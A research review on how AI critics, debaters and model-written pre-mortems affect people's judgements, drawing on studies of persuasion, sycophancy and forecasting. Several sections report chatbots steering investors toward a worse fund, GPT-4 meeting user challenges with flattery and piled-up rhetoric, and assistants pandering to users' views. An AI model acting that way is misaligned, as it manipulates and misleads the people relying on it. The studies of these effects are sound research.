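Labelling a critic as a devil's advocate tells people that it will argue for one side, which might be enough to make them cautious. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots with a financial interest. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index. One fund charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

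Each investor had already decided how much to invest in each of six periods. For someone investing 100 units each time, the first fund leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units per purchase before any gains or losses, and the second leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, so the second is better however the market performs. For someone investing less than 67 units each time, the first is better. This calculation shows which fund is better, but only 64% of people without advice chose the better one.

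The researchers told a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which fund to promote. They chose the fund at random:

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the source promoted it | Chose the better fund when the source promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Human lay adviser with a commission | 80% | 49% |

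The chatbot was about as influential when investors knew that the bank had an interest in their choice as when they did not. Another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that this participant's bonus depended on their decision but not which fund would trigger it, so they had reason to be suspicious but did not know which way to adjust their choice.

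Greubel and colleagues tested an adviser, so their experiment is only an analogy for a critic. A user of a devil's advocate knows which side it will argue, which is more useful than knowing only that it may be biased. The model's behavior is a closer parallel. When asked neutrally, it chose the better fund in 99% of 1,000 test cases, so it could identify that fund but still argued effectively against it when told to. This is a reason to make both a neutral request and an opposing one, in separate conversations.

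### Arguing back and checking elsewhere

A user who doubts an objection may ask the critic to justify it. In a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees questioned an adviser in this way, challenging GPT-4's answers while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend for investment (Walsh, *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article for MIT's business school). The researchers examined 4,339 prompts. The study included 244 consultants, according to *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026), and the 72 were those who tried to check the model's output.

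When the consultants first questioned an answer, GPT-4 typically added statistics and other supporting information. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it combined appeals to logic, its credibility and its rapport with the user. The model used agreeable language to defend its own view, so its behaviour was not sycophantic.

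The consultants were challenging an AI adviser, so this does not test how an AI critic affects its user. It does suggest that a critic told to maintain its objection could answer each challenge with more arguments, and that the user might give in from fatigue. Walsh describes the model's tactics but does not report how often they changed a decision or how the consultants would have done without challenging it. The model, GPT-4, is also several generations old.

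The researchers recommend checking a model's output outside the conversation and using separate models to criticise it. People must still decide whether to trust a separate critic, so much depends on how well they can check facts elsewhere. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who read Wikipedia passages were about as accurate overall as people who read the model's explanation (73% compared with 74%). When the explanation was wrong, readers of the passages got 54% right, compared with 35% for readers of the explanation. Reading the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation.

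Those participants were given the relevant passages, which contained all the evidence they needed for about four claims in five. People who had to find the evidence themselves did worse. In their main study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

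The lists did not help. People with them got 73% right, and people without them got 74%. In both groups, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Some treated the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and concluded that it had to be correct.

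The lists contained research suggestions, not objections, so this study too offers only an analogy for an AI critic. Experts judged that only 39% of the points on the lists for wrongly answered questions would help a non-expert find the right answer, and many would have taken a long time to investigate. An AI critic could cause the same problem by raising broad doubts that its user cannot settle in 20 minutes of searching. An objection is easier to check if it names the contract clause, sales record or test result that would show whether it is right.

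## Effects on confirmation bias: what people look for and how they weigh it

Whether someone checks an objection depends partly on what they already believe. Confirmation bias can affect the question a person asks, the evidence they read and the weight they give it. Suppose a café owner wants to stay open until ten. The owner asks a chatbot how staying open later raises sales, reads about cafés that did well from it, and decides that a paragraph on staff costs applies only to bigger businesses.

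An AI critic could ask whether staying open late pays at all, describe cafés that lost money doing it, or ask the owner to work out the wages. A chatbot that follows the owner's lead may strengthen the bias instead. Experiments on these effects measure different things: whether people look for more opposing material, become less confident, change their minds or become more accurate. An experiment can find any one of these without the others.

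### The question people ask

People often ask slanted questions without meaning to. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then what they would type into Google. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the searches were slanted toward one answer, and the slant tended to match the person's beliefs (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). In a second study, on foods whose health effects people were unsure about, only 8% said they had been trying to confirm what they thought.

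The answer to a slanted question can change readers' beliefs even when they did not choose the question. In one experiment, 774 people were randomly assigned to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On three of the four topics, the two groups' beliefs ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. A caveat at the end of a favourable answer is therefore a poor substitute for a proper objection.

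Getting people to correct for their own questions helped only partly. A second search made no clear difference, but asking people beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs, a version of considering the opposite, reduced the gap between the groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. In another study of 793 people, a chatbot that gave several perspectives whatever the question shifted beliefs by 0.58 points compared with one that answered narrowly. People found the broad answers just as useful and relevant. All these studies measured beliefs, so they do not show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

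People may also ask more slanted questions when they chat than when they type keywords. In an early test, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 people research a contested US policy, such as universal health care, with a search engine, a chatbot built on GPT-4, or a version of the chatbot that cited its sources. All three drew on the same balanced set of documents. The share of queries that favoured a person's view exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the version that cited its sources.

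The researchers then recruited 148 more people to use chatbots that either supported or opposed their views, and compared them with the chatbot users from the first experiment. The supportive chatbot raised the difference to 42.9 points. With the opposing one, it was 12.3, which was not significantly different from the neutral chatbot's 15.6. Hearing the other side did not lead people to ask about it, so an AI critic probably has to raise opposing questions itself.

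### The evidence they read

A chatbot can mislead a person who weighs evidence correctly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this with a number game. A player sees 2-4-6 and has to find the rule behind it, which is that all three numbers are even. The player guesses "even numbers rising by two", and an agreeable chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

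That example fits both rules. How much it should change the player's mind depends on how the chatbot picked it:

- **If the chatbot picked at random,** 8-10-12 favours the narrow rule. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one in ten examples of the broad rule rises by two, while every example of the narrow rule does. The odds on the narrow rule are then multiplied by ten. A player who began at 50% should be 91% sure after one such example and 99% sure after two.
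- **If the chatbot picked to match the guess,** it would have offered a triple rising by two under either rule. The example says nothing about which rule is right, and the player should stay at 50%.

A player who wrongly assumes the first method will become nearly certain of the wrong rule without any confirmation bias.

Batista and Griffiths ran the game with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Players guessed the rule three times and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. Every example satisfied the true rule.

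| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot that contradicted players is the closest to an AI critic. It left them much less confident than the chatbot whose examples fitted their guesses, but they were not significantly more likely to find the rule (p = 0.143). Their lower confidence was still an improvement, since most of them were wrong. Random examples seem to have worked better than targeted contradiction, though more people dropped out of the random-example group. This may be because a contradiction still depends on the player's guess. For example, the triple 2-8-14 rules out steps of two, but a player may switch to "rising in equal steps".

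On political questions, one-sided evidence also makes people surer of themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and health care. Short conversations with chatbots told to validate people's views made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots told to challenge those views had the opposite effect. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), the third experiment separated facts from validation by having some chatbots agree or disagree without giving facts. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and the validation accounted for people's enjoyment.

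People rated the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. An AI critic may therefore seem less trustworthy than a chatbot that agrees with the user, even when both are equally one-sided.

A chatbot may select evidence to suit a user's views even when the user has not stated them. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, used language models to play users who held various political positions but never named them. The chatbots recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. In 60–90% of conversations, they moved towards the user's initial viewpoint. The audit did not test how real people would respond.

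### Evidence that ordinary chatbots moderate people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that everyday chatbot use pushes people away from the direction they already lean, the opposite of what the evidence above suggests. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided at once, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

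The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. Without a chatbot, the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. It also reduced errors on questions with a right answer by 0.12 standard deviations and made people more confident. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

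With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments were supportive and the narrowing almost disappeared. Sycophancy therefore did harm, but at ordinary levels the useful information outweighed that harm. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less.

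The number game probably had a different result because the chatbot's examples were the only evidence players had, whereas in the 30 decisions more than a third of the chatbot's arguments went against the user, and it could supply facts and calculations. Politics may differ too, because people's political views are part of their identity. But Conlon and Schwardmann report that the standard chatbots in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues had no effect on political attitudes, and that only chatbots given special instructions sometimes did.

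In experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a personal conflict and more certain that they were right. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison was with a chatbot designed not to be sycophantic. The result therefore shows that the two chatbots had different effects, but not that talking to the sycophantic one was worse than talking to none.

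### The weight they give it

People can read an opposing argument, and even repeat it, without giving it much weight. In the second experiment by Sharma and colleagues, participants wrote a short essay after using either a neutral or an opposing chatbot. The share of sentences supporting the writer's original view exceeded the share opposing it by 35 percentage points with the neutral chatbot and 16 points with the opposing one, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. But the opposing chatbot did not significantly change people's attitudes or their tendency to agree more with a new article on their own side than with one on the other side.

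They may have paid less attention to the opposing material. In the first experiment, people in the two chatbot groups spent an average of 117 seconds reading answers that fitted their views and 79 seconds reading answers that did not.

Objections that do influence people may influence them too much. In the human part of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged factual claims about Covid-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. After giving a first verdict, each person questioned either one GPT-4o consultant, which argued for a randomly chosen answer, or two GPT-4o debaters on opposite sides.

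In 223 sessions, the lone consultant argued against the person's first verdict, much as an AI critic would. People gave up 62 of their 83 wrong answers, but also 71 of their 140 right ones. About 60% of verdicts changed, and accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, though the drop could easily be due to chance. After hearing two debaters, people changed only about a quarter of their verdicts, but their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better than with the lone consultant. People who want to judge a claim accurately are therefore better off asking for the case on both sides, even though a lone critic changes more minds.

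*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings or none. People with openly partisan assistants performed better, engaged more and were less biased in their evaluations than people with neutral ones. The benefits were larger when the assistant's politics opposed the user's. The researchers think a neutral assistant may encourage people to stop thinking for themselves.

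But participants trusted the partisan assistants less, underrating them and overrating the neutral ones. Offering two assistants, with biases on either side of the user's own position, closed the gap between people's perceived and actual performance.

Wording can also make people more receptive to opposing material. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that readers were more open to news from the opposing political side after a language model had rewritten it. The rewriting affected simulated readers' perceptions of bias, trustworthiness and comprehensiveness more than real readers' perceptions. A team that tests an AI critic's wording on simulated users may therefore overestimate its effect on real ones.

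### A chatbot tested on four other biases

The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public policy, tested whether a chatbot can reduce errors in people's decisions, using 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Its report, *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), covers four biases but not confirmation bias. One of the four, the sunk cost effect, also keeps people attached to a plan they have already made.

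BIT randomly divided people into four groups. One had no chatbot, one could consult a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one had to send that chatbot at least one message before answering. The fourth group also had to send a message, but its chatbot asked questions to make people reflect and had instructions not to give answers.

In the sunk cost scenario, a club had booked a hotel room for a meeting when a better room became available for free. Half the participants read that the club had paid a non-refundable $300, and half read that it had paid $30. The table compares how much each bias affected people without a chatbot and people who had to use the chatbot that gave answers.

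| Bias | What BIT measured | No chatbot | Required chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Extra people keeping the hotel after paying $300 rather than $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra people abandoning the more reliable route to an airport after one unlucky delay | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Shift in the median estimate of daily US births after seeing 50,000 rather than 100 | About 24,000 | About 2,000 |
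| Decoy effect | Fall in people choosing a cheap subscription once a pointless third option appeared | About 10 points | About 30 points |

The chatbot reduced three of the biases and made the fourth worse. One choice included a pointless option, a print magazine at the same price as print and online access together. In BIT's own trials, the chatbot correctly identified this option as a decoy that pushes people towards the expensive bundle, but then recommended the bundle as the most logical choice.

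The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, though it did make some people's answers to two moral dilemmas more consistent. This is discouraging evidence about critics that only ask questions. The other chatbot may have succeeded largely because it usually pointed to the better option and people followed its advice. When BIT set new sunk cost and decoy problems without the chatbots, people who had used one earlier did no better than people who had not.

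Dropout weakens all these results. Among people without a chatbot, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use the chatbot that gave answers and 65% of those with the reflective one. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

### Which outcomes changed

The table sets out what the main comparisons measured. A dash means that the study did not report that outcome for the comparison.

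| Comparison | Asking for opposing material | Confidence | View or choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues: opposing or neutral chatbot | No clear change | – | No clear change | – |
| Leung and Urminsky: broad or narrow chatbot | – | – | Shifted | – |
| Batista and Griffiths: contradicting or fitting examples | – | Lower | – | No clear change |
| Rathje and colleagues: disagreeable chatbot | – | Lower | Less extreme | – |
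| Conlon and Schwardmann: ordinary chatbot or none | – | Higher | Closer to the other side | Higher, where there was a right answer |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*: lone opponent, before and after | – | – | About 60% changed | No clear change |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*: two debaters, before and after | – | – | About 26% changed | Higher |
| *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*: partisan or neutral assistant | – | – | – | Better performance |
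| BIT: required chatbot or none | – | – | Less biased on three tasks, more on one | – |

As with the pre-mortem experiments, a change in confidence alone does not show whether people's judgements improved.

### Whether a weak objection can backfire

A weak objection might do more harm than no objection, because refuting it feels like winning the argument. In a related effect that psychologists call inoculation, practice in rejecting weak arguments makes people more resistant to strong ones. The best evidence that objections can backfire comes from Nemeth's experiments, in which people who listened to a human devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original position.

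Most of the chatbot experiments suggest that objections soften or change people's views. Disagreeable chatbots made political attitudes less extreme, and people facing a lone Covid consultant gave up their verdicts more often than they defended them. In the 30 decisions, people moved further from their initial leaning when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for objections to entrench people.

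These experiments did not deliberately vary the quality of the objections. GPT-4o arguing from scientific sources produces stronger objections than a model that has no good ones left to raise against a sound plan. A proper test would give one group strong objections to a flawed plan and another group an equally long list of weak ones, then show everyone the plan's real flaw and compare how seriously each group took it.

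A weak list of objections can also mislead someone who reasons carefully. If an AI critic misses most serious flaws, a list of minor objections is no better evidence that a plan is sound than a sycophantic model's approval. A manager who overestimates how many serious flaws the critic finds will be far too reassured by the list.

### Making a settled decision look tested

It is easy to make the same mistake when a decision is already final. Suppose a company has signed the lease on a new office, and a manager then asks an AI critic for objections, replies to all ten, and attaches the exchange to the board paper. The plan looks well tested to the board, even though none of the objections could have changed it.

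No experiment seems to have tested whether AI objections lend this kind of false credibility to a decision that is already settled, but some findings make it plausible. In the 30 decisions, a few minutes with the ordinary chatbot made people more confident that they had chosen well, even on matters of preference with no right answer. BIT concluded from its experiment that AI can provide "a specious rationale for an unsound choice". For example, the chatbot's advice on magazine subscriptions looked like careful reasoning because it named the trick, but it still recommended the bundle.

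Some evidence points the other way: people became less sure of themselves after talking to disagreeable chatbots or seeing examples that contradicted their guesses. But they had only stated an opinion or a guess and could revise it without losing anything, unlike a manager who has signed a lease. The experiments also measured the confidence of the person in the conversation, while the board only reads the record of it.

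Researchers could test how a record of AI objections affects a board by giving people a plan with a known serious flaw, with or without a list of minor AI objections and the manager's replies. If people who saw the list were more likely to approve the plan, the list would be giving it false credibility. Until someone runs this test, a board can ask whether the decision was still open when the critic saw the plan and what the manager changed as a result. A manager can make the first answer easy to check by writing down, before reading the objections, what finding would be enough to reverse the decision.

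## Pre-mortems written by language models

Teams hold a pre-mortem while they can still change the plan. A language model can write one in under a minute. The user gives the model the plan, says that the plan has failed, and asks why. The answer resembles the list a team has at the end of Klein's one-hour meeting. Researchers have compared model-written lists with human ones, but they have rarely checked either kind against what later went wrong.

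### From a plan to a list of failures

In an invented example, a town library will replace its lending software over the weekend of 6 and 7 March 2027. The two-page plan covers the transfer of 14,000 members' accounts, two hours of training for each staff member, and a contract for weekday phone support from the supplier. The library also opens on Saturdays. The manager gives a model the whole plan with this request: "It is 1 June 2027. The library switched to the new software in March and has since gone back to the old system. Explain what went wrong. For each cause, give the earliest sign that staff could have noticed and a change to the plan that would have helped. Rank the causes by likelihood."

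The imagined date affects the answer. If it were 9 March, the model would probably describe a bad weekend, whereas 1 June leaves time for slower failures. The request also defines failure as going back to the old system, so the model does not have to guess what the manager fears. It might return this list:

| Cause of failure | Early warning sign | Change to the plan | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
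| The transfer attached loans to the wrong members, because the old system had reused card numbers | Names and loans do not match in a trial transfer | Transfer 200 accounts in January and postpone the switch if any are wrong | 40% |
| Staff could not process reservations after two hours' training | Staff are still asking for help at a practice desk | Set up a practice desk two weeks before the switch | 35% |
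| The software broke down on a Saturday, when the supplier was closed | The supplier has named no weekend contact by February | Buy weekend support for the first three months | 20% |

The last cause comes from the plan, which mentions only weekday support. The first cause is a guess based on what often goes wrong in data transfers, since the plan doesn't mention card numbers. A librarian who knows the old system could confirm or dismiss it in minutes. The warning signs are useful because staff would see them before the switch, whereas a sign like "Members complain about wrong fines" would come too late.

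*When leadership blocks your pre-mortem*, an article on the website of the training organisation Scrum.org, gives human teams similar questions to ask about each critical failure: what it would look like, what early warnings they would see and what they could do that week to prevent it. It also asks for a backup plan, which the library's manager forgot to request. The obvious backup is to keep the old system available until June.

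### What the percentages mean

The likelihoods are the most misleading part of the list. The model produced numbers that look plausible beside the causes, but it did not count how many library software projects had failed for each reason. Another run might produce different numbers.

Because the request assumed failure, even a well-founded 40% would be the chance that mixed-up accounts were to blame if the library's project failed, not the overall chance that the library mixes up its accounts. If one such project in ten fails, the chance of failing for this reason is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%.

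Models have also been weak at estimating probabilities when asked for them directly. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of the year. They graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, only slightly better than answering 50% every time.

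Those models are two years old, and newer ones may forecast better. To find out whether the likelihoods in pre-mortems are accurate, researchers would have to collect many failed projects and check whether causes rated at 40% were to blame about 40% of the time. Until then, the library would do better to order its checks by how much damage each cause would do and how quickly staff can rule it out.

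### Assuming failure with nothing to lose

Brookings' *The art and science of pre-mortems* explains that assuming failure reduces people's overconfidence and makes it easier for them to voice doubts. These benefits may not apply to a model, which has no career to protect and no inside knowledge to hold back.

A pre-mortem prompt states that the plan has failed, and the model naturally continues the text by explaining why. The main benefit of this framing is probably that it avoids sycophancy, since the user never asks whether the plan is good. The drawback is that the model, like any critic ordered to object, will explain the failure of a sound plan as readily as that of a flawed one.

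People list more reasons for a failure when they treat it as certain. A language model will list 30 reasons if someone asks for 30, so assuming failure would help only if it produced better reasons than a plain request for risks. None of the studies in this section tests whether it does.

*Problems with Premortems* found that people tended to blame their imagined failures on bad luck and other things outside their control. A model might avoid this bias because it has no reason to protect the team's pride. But the plan's owner usually writes the description the model works from, and may leave out the team's own weaknesses. The manager can ask the model separately for causes that the team could have prevented.

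In *Can AI Do Pre-Mortems for Us?*, an April 2025 article for *Psychology Today*, Klein considered whether a model could take over the exercise. He praised the lists that AI produced but argued that the exercise loses its social value when a machine does it. McDermott's experience at a project kick-off some twenty years earlier illustrates that value. McDermott, then a new graduate, felt pressure to say something insightful when Klein, who owned the company, announced that the project had failed. McDermott has long forgotten the project's details but remembers that the exercise got everyone talking and brought them together as a team.

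A manager who reads a model's list alone gets none of this, and the library's staff might never mention what they know about the card numbers. They can keep most of the benefit by holding the meeting first and then using the model's list to look for gaps.

### Students' reasons and GPT-4's

Veinott and Lehman (2024), who had already studied human pre-mortems, made the most direct comparison between those and model-written ones. In *Adaptive Planning*, they compared students' reasons for a plan's failure with GPT-4's evaluation of the same plan. Their case study is qualitative, and they describe the comparison as a first step towards a conceptual evaluation. It can show how the reasons resemble each other or differ, but not which ones would prove right.

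How closely a model's reasons match the students' would not settle whether a team should use the model. If the reasons match, a team could save time by using the model alone but would gain little by using both. If they differ, combining them gives the team a wider range of reasons, which helps only if the additional ones are sound.

Comparing a model with students is also an easy test, because students, like the model, usually know a plan only from its description. Neither could have known about the shortcut that the developers in Klein's military case had kept to themselves. Comparing the model with the people who have to carry out the plan would be a harder test and more useful to a manager.

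### Teams with and without a model

Govers and colleagues compared teams working with and without a language model. The teams listed the benefits and risks of an AI product, along with ways to reduce the risks. A list of risks and ways to reduce them is much of what a pre-mortem produces, but the study did not test pre-mortems because the teams did not assume the product had failed.

The researchers first developed their assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in five workshops with 28 people. An early version posted ideas on the team's shared online board every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version responded only when the team asked. It could give hints, refine ideas already on the board, sort notes into groups and find real incidents in which AI had caused harm.

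Ten further workshops with 54 people tested this version. Six teams considered a chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support, and four considered a system for monitoring and allocating kidneys for transplant. Half of the teams for each product had the assistant. The teams used one of three methods:

- **Futures Wheel:** the team imagines that the product has become widespread, then works outwards through the consequences and their further consequences.
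- **Empathy Mapping:** the team describes what a particular person affected by the product would see, hear, say, do, think and feel.
- **Free-form brainstorming:** the team starts from a blank board. Only the chatbot teams used this method.

Five raters from a pool of 90 then scored each idea. Everyone in the pool worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. The table gives the results for risks. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences between teams with and without AI.

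| Risks | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.86* | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Likelihood (1–7) | 4.83* | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.56* | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Specific to this product (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96* | 1.75 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

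When the chatbot teams used AI, their risks seemed more plausible, likely and severe, but no more original. The kidney teams' risks became more specific to the product but did not otherwise improve. Govers and colleagues conclude that a model helps most when the team knows enough to build on its suggestions, and few participants would have known much about allocating kidneys.

AI help increased the number of risks less than the overall totals suggest. For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more entries, but much of the increase came from benefits, which rose from 29 to 68, while risks rose by a fifth. For the kidney system, the published counts show 138 entries with AI and 98 without, an increase of 41%, although the paper's text gives 22%. Three-quarters of the 40 extra entries were ways to reduce risks, which rose from 29 to 59, and the raters judged these slightly more effective.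 On specialist subjects, a model may therefore be more useful for dealing with risks than for finding them.

These comparisons rest on very few teams: three with AI and three without for the chatbot, and two of each for the kidney system. The statistical analysis accounted for the brainstorming method and AI help but not for differences between individual teams. One unusually good team could therefore explain much of a result that looks highly significant.

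The researchers also noticed that the risks people wrote were more systemic and longer-term, while the AI's were mostly about the capabilities of the product's model. Hypothetically, a person might worry that teenagers who grow up with the companion will find friendships harder, while the AI might list the risk that the companion gives bad medical advice. The researchers noticed this while reading the ideas and did not count how many fit the pattern. If the pattern holds more widely, a team that starts from a model's list may overlook slow harms that no single component causes.

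After the workshop, chatbot teams that used the AI assistant were less anxious about the product than those without it (1.77 compared with 2.47 out of 5) and more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to friends or family (2.74 compared with 1.97). A human pre-mortem usually has the opposite effect. The extra comfort may have been justified, since the teams with the assistant also had more ways to reduce the risks, but the study did not check whether any of those ways worked.

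### Hints first, structure later

Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the assistant. Teams turned to it mostly when they had run out of ideas or time, and one participant said none of them had wanted to use it until they had come up with their own ideas. Participants valued how it sorted notes more than the ideas it gave them. Another participant warned that people under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said".

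Govers and colleagues therefore advise designers to let the assistant do more as a session goes on. After the early hints and any fact checks the team requests, it can group notes, remove duplicates and point out neglected themes. When the team is deciding what to do, the assistant can propose complete solutions or an unlikely scenario to restart the discussion.

At the library, staff would write down their own reasons for failure before consulting the model. If they ran out of ideas, a question from the model about what happens outside office hours could lead someone to remember the Saturday opening. The model would sort the causes and draft warning signs only after that. This takes longer than asking for a finished table, but the staff do the thinking that Klein worries they would lose.

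### Pre-mortem prompts in forecasting

Forecasting allows stricter tests than brainstorming because researchers can compare the answers with what happened. Schoenegger and colleagues tested 37 prompts besides a plain request for a probability. Their pre-mortem prompt combined a pre-mortem with its opposite by asking the model to imagine that the event had definitely happened and explain why, then do the same for the event not happening.

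The pre-mortem prompt improved the average Brier score by a small, statistically insignificant 0.008 (p = 0.774 after correction for multiple comparisons). Asking for pros and cons improved it by 0.009, which was also not significant. The pre-mortem did somewhat better in a simpler analysis, but its effect was still not significant after correction. In a second study, which added two models trained to reason before answering, a pre-mortem combined with a request to consider other scenarios did no better than the plain request.

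The pre-mortem prompt did not make the models' forecasts more cautious. They were 15.4 percentage points from 50% on average, compared with 13.4 for the plain request. The prompt is only loosely comparable to a human pre-mortem because it also asked for reasons why the event would happen. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a technique that reduces overconfidence in people will do the same in models.

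The reasons behind a forecast can be useful even if the forecast is poor. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) examines these reasons and defines a crux as a question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. For the library, a crux might be whether the old system reused card numbers. If a model could name the cruxes in advance, a team would know what to find out before deciding.

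The researchers took 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, and had a model forecast each about 30 times, with a new web search each time. They extracted the questions on which those forecasts disagreed. Separately, they asked another model to predict those questions, using 11 prompts. In one, a devil's advocate prompt, they had the model argue for both outcomes. In another, a pre-mortem, they told the model that "the consensus forecast turned out to be badly wrong" and asked it to work backwards.

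For each event, the researchers pooled 25 predicted questions with 25 from the forecasts and grouped those with the same meaning. On average, 39.9% of the groups contained questions of both kinds, compared with 70.9% when the researchers randomly reassigned which questions were labelled as predicted. The predicted questions were thus largely about different things from those the forecasts disagreed on.

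The result is weak evidence about pre-mortems in particular, because the researchers pooled the questions from all 11 prompts. The pre-mortem probably supplied only two or three of the 25 questions scored for each event. The predicting model also saw only the event's description, not the results of the web searches. For example, it produced a question about whether Frontier Airlines would have enough cash to avoid bankruptcy, but the forecasts also differed on the restructuring of Spirit, another budget airline, which had come up in the searches.

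Missing information does not fully explain the low overlap. In a second test on 59 college basketball games, the model that predicted the questions was given the same scouting reports used for the forecasts. Overlap was still only 13.4%, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. This test did not use the pre-mortem prompt, but it shows that a model may miss the decisive uncertainties even when given the full plan.

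In the basketball test, asking for more specific answers made the model's predicted questions more precise but no closer to what the forecasts disagreed about. With the original prompt, 32% of the predicted questions stated a particular value, such as a team's turnover rate, compared with 91% of the questions from the forecasts. A prompt that asked for specifics raised the model's share to 97%, but the overlap between the two sets of questions stayed at about 17%, the same as in a rerun of the original prompt that day. A manager who asks for specific causes may likewise get exact figures about the wrong problems.

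Extracting questions from a finished forecast worked much better than asking for them in advance. Questions extracted from one basketball forecast fell 6.4 points short of the shuffled overlap, while those predicted in advance fell 26.8 points short. More forecasts yielded more questions, from about four distinct cruxes with two forecasts to 28 with nine. For the library, this suggests asking for several complete assessments of the plan in separate conversations, then looking for facts they disagree on. Reber and colleagues tested only forecasts of single events and leave open whether the method works for plans.

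They also did not test whether the predicted questions were bad ones. A question that the forecasts never disagreed about may still decide the outcome. They mention a separate benchmark, CruxBench, that comes closer to measuring importance. It scores how far the answer to a model's question moves a prediction market. The strongest model did only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.016 bits (a unit of information) compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked the moment at random.

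### Whether the predicted failures happen

Researchers can measure how many important risks a pre-mortem covers only if they know which risks were important. In the torpedo experiment with human teams, they knew this from the historical record. The studies of model-written lists have no such record to check against, so they can show that a list is longer or covers more topics, but not how many important risks it missed.

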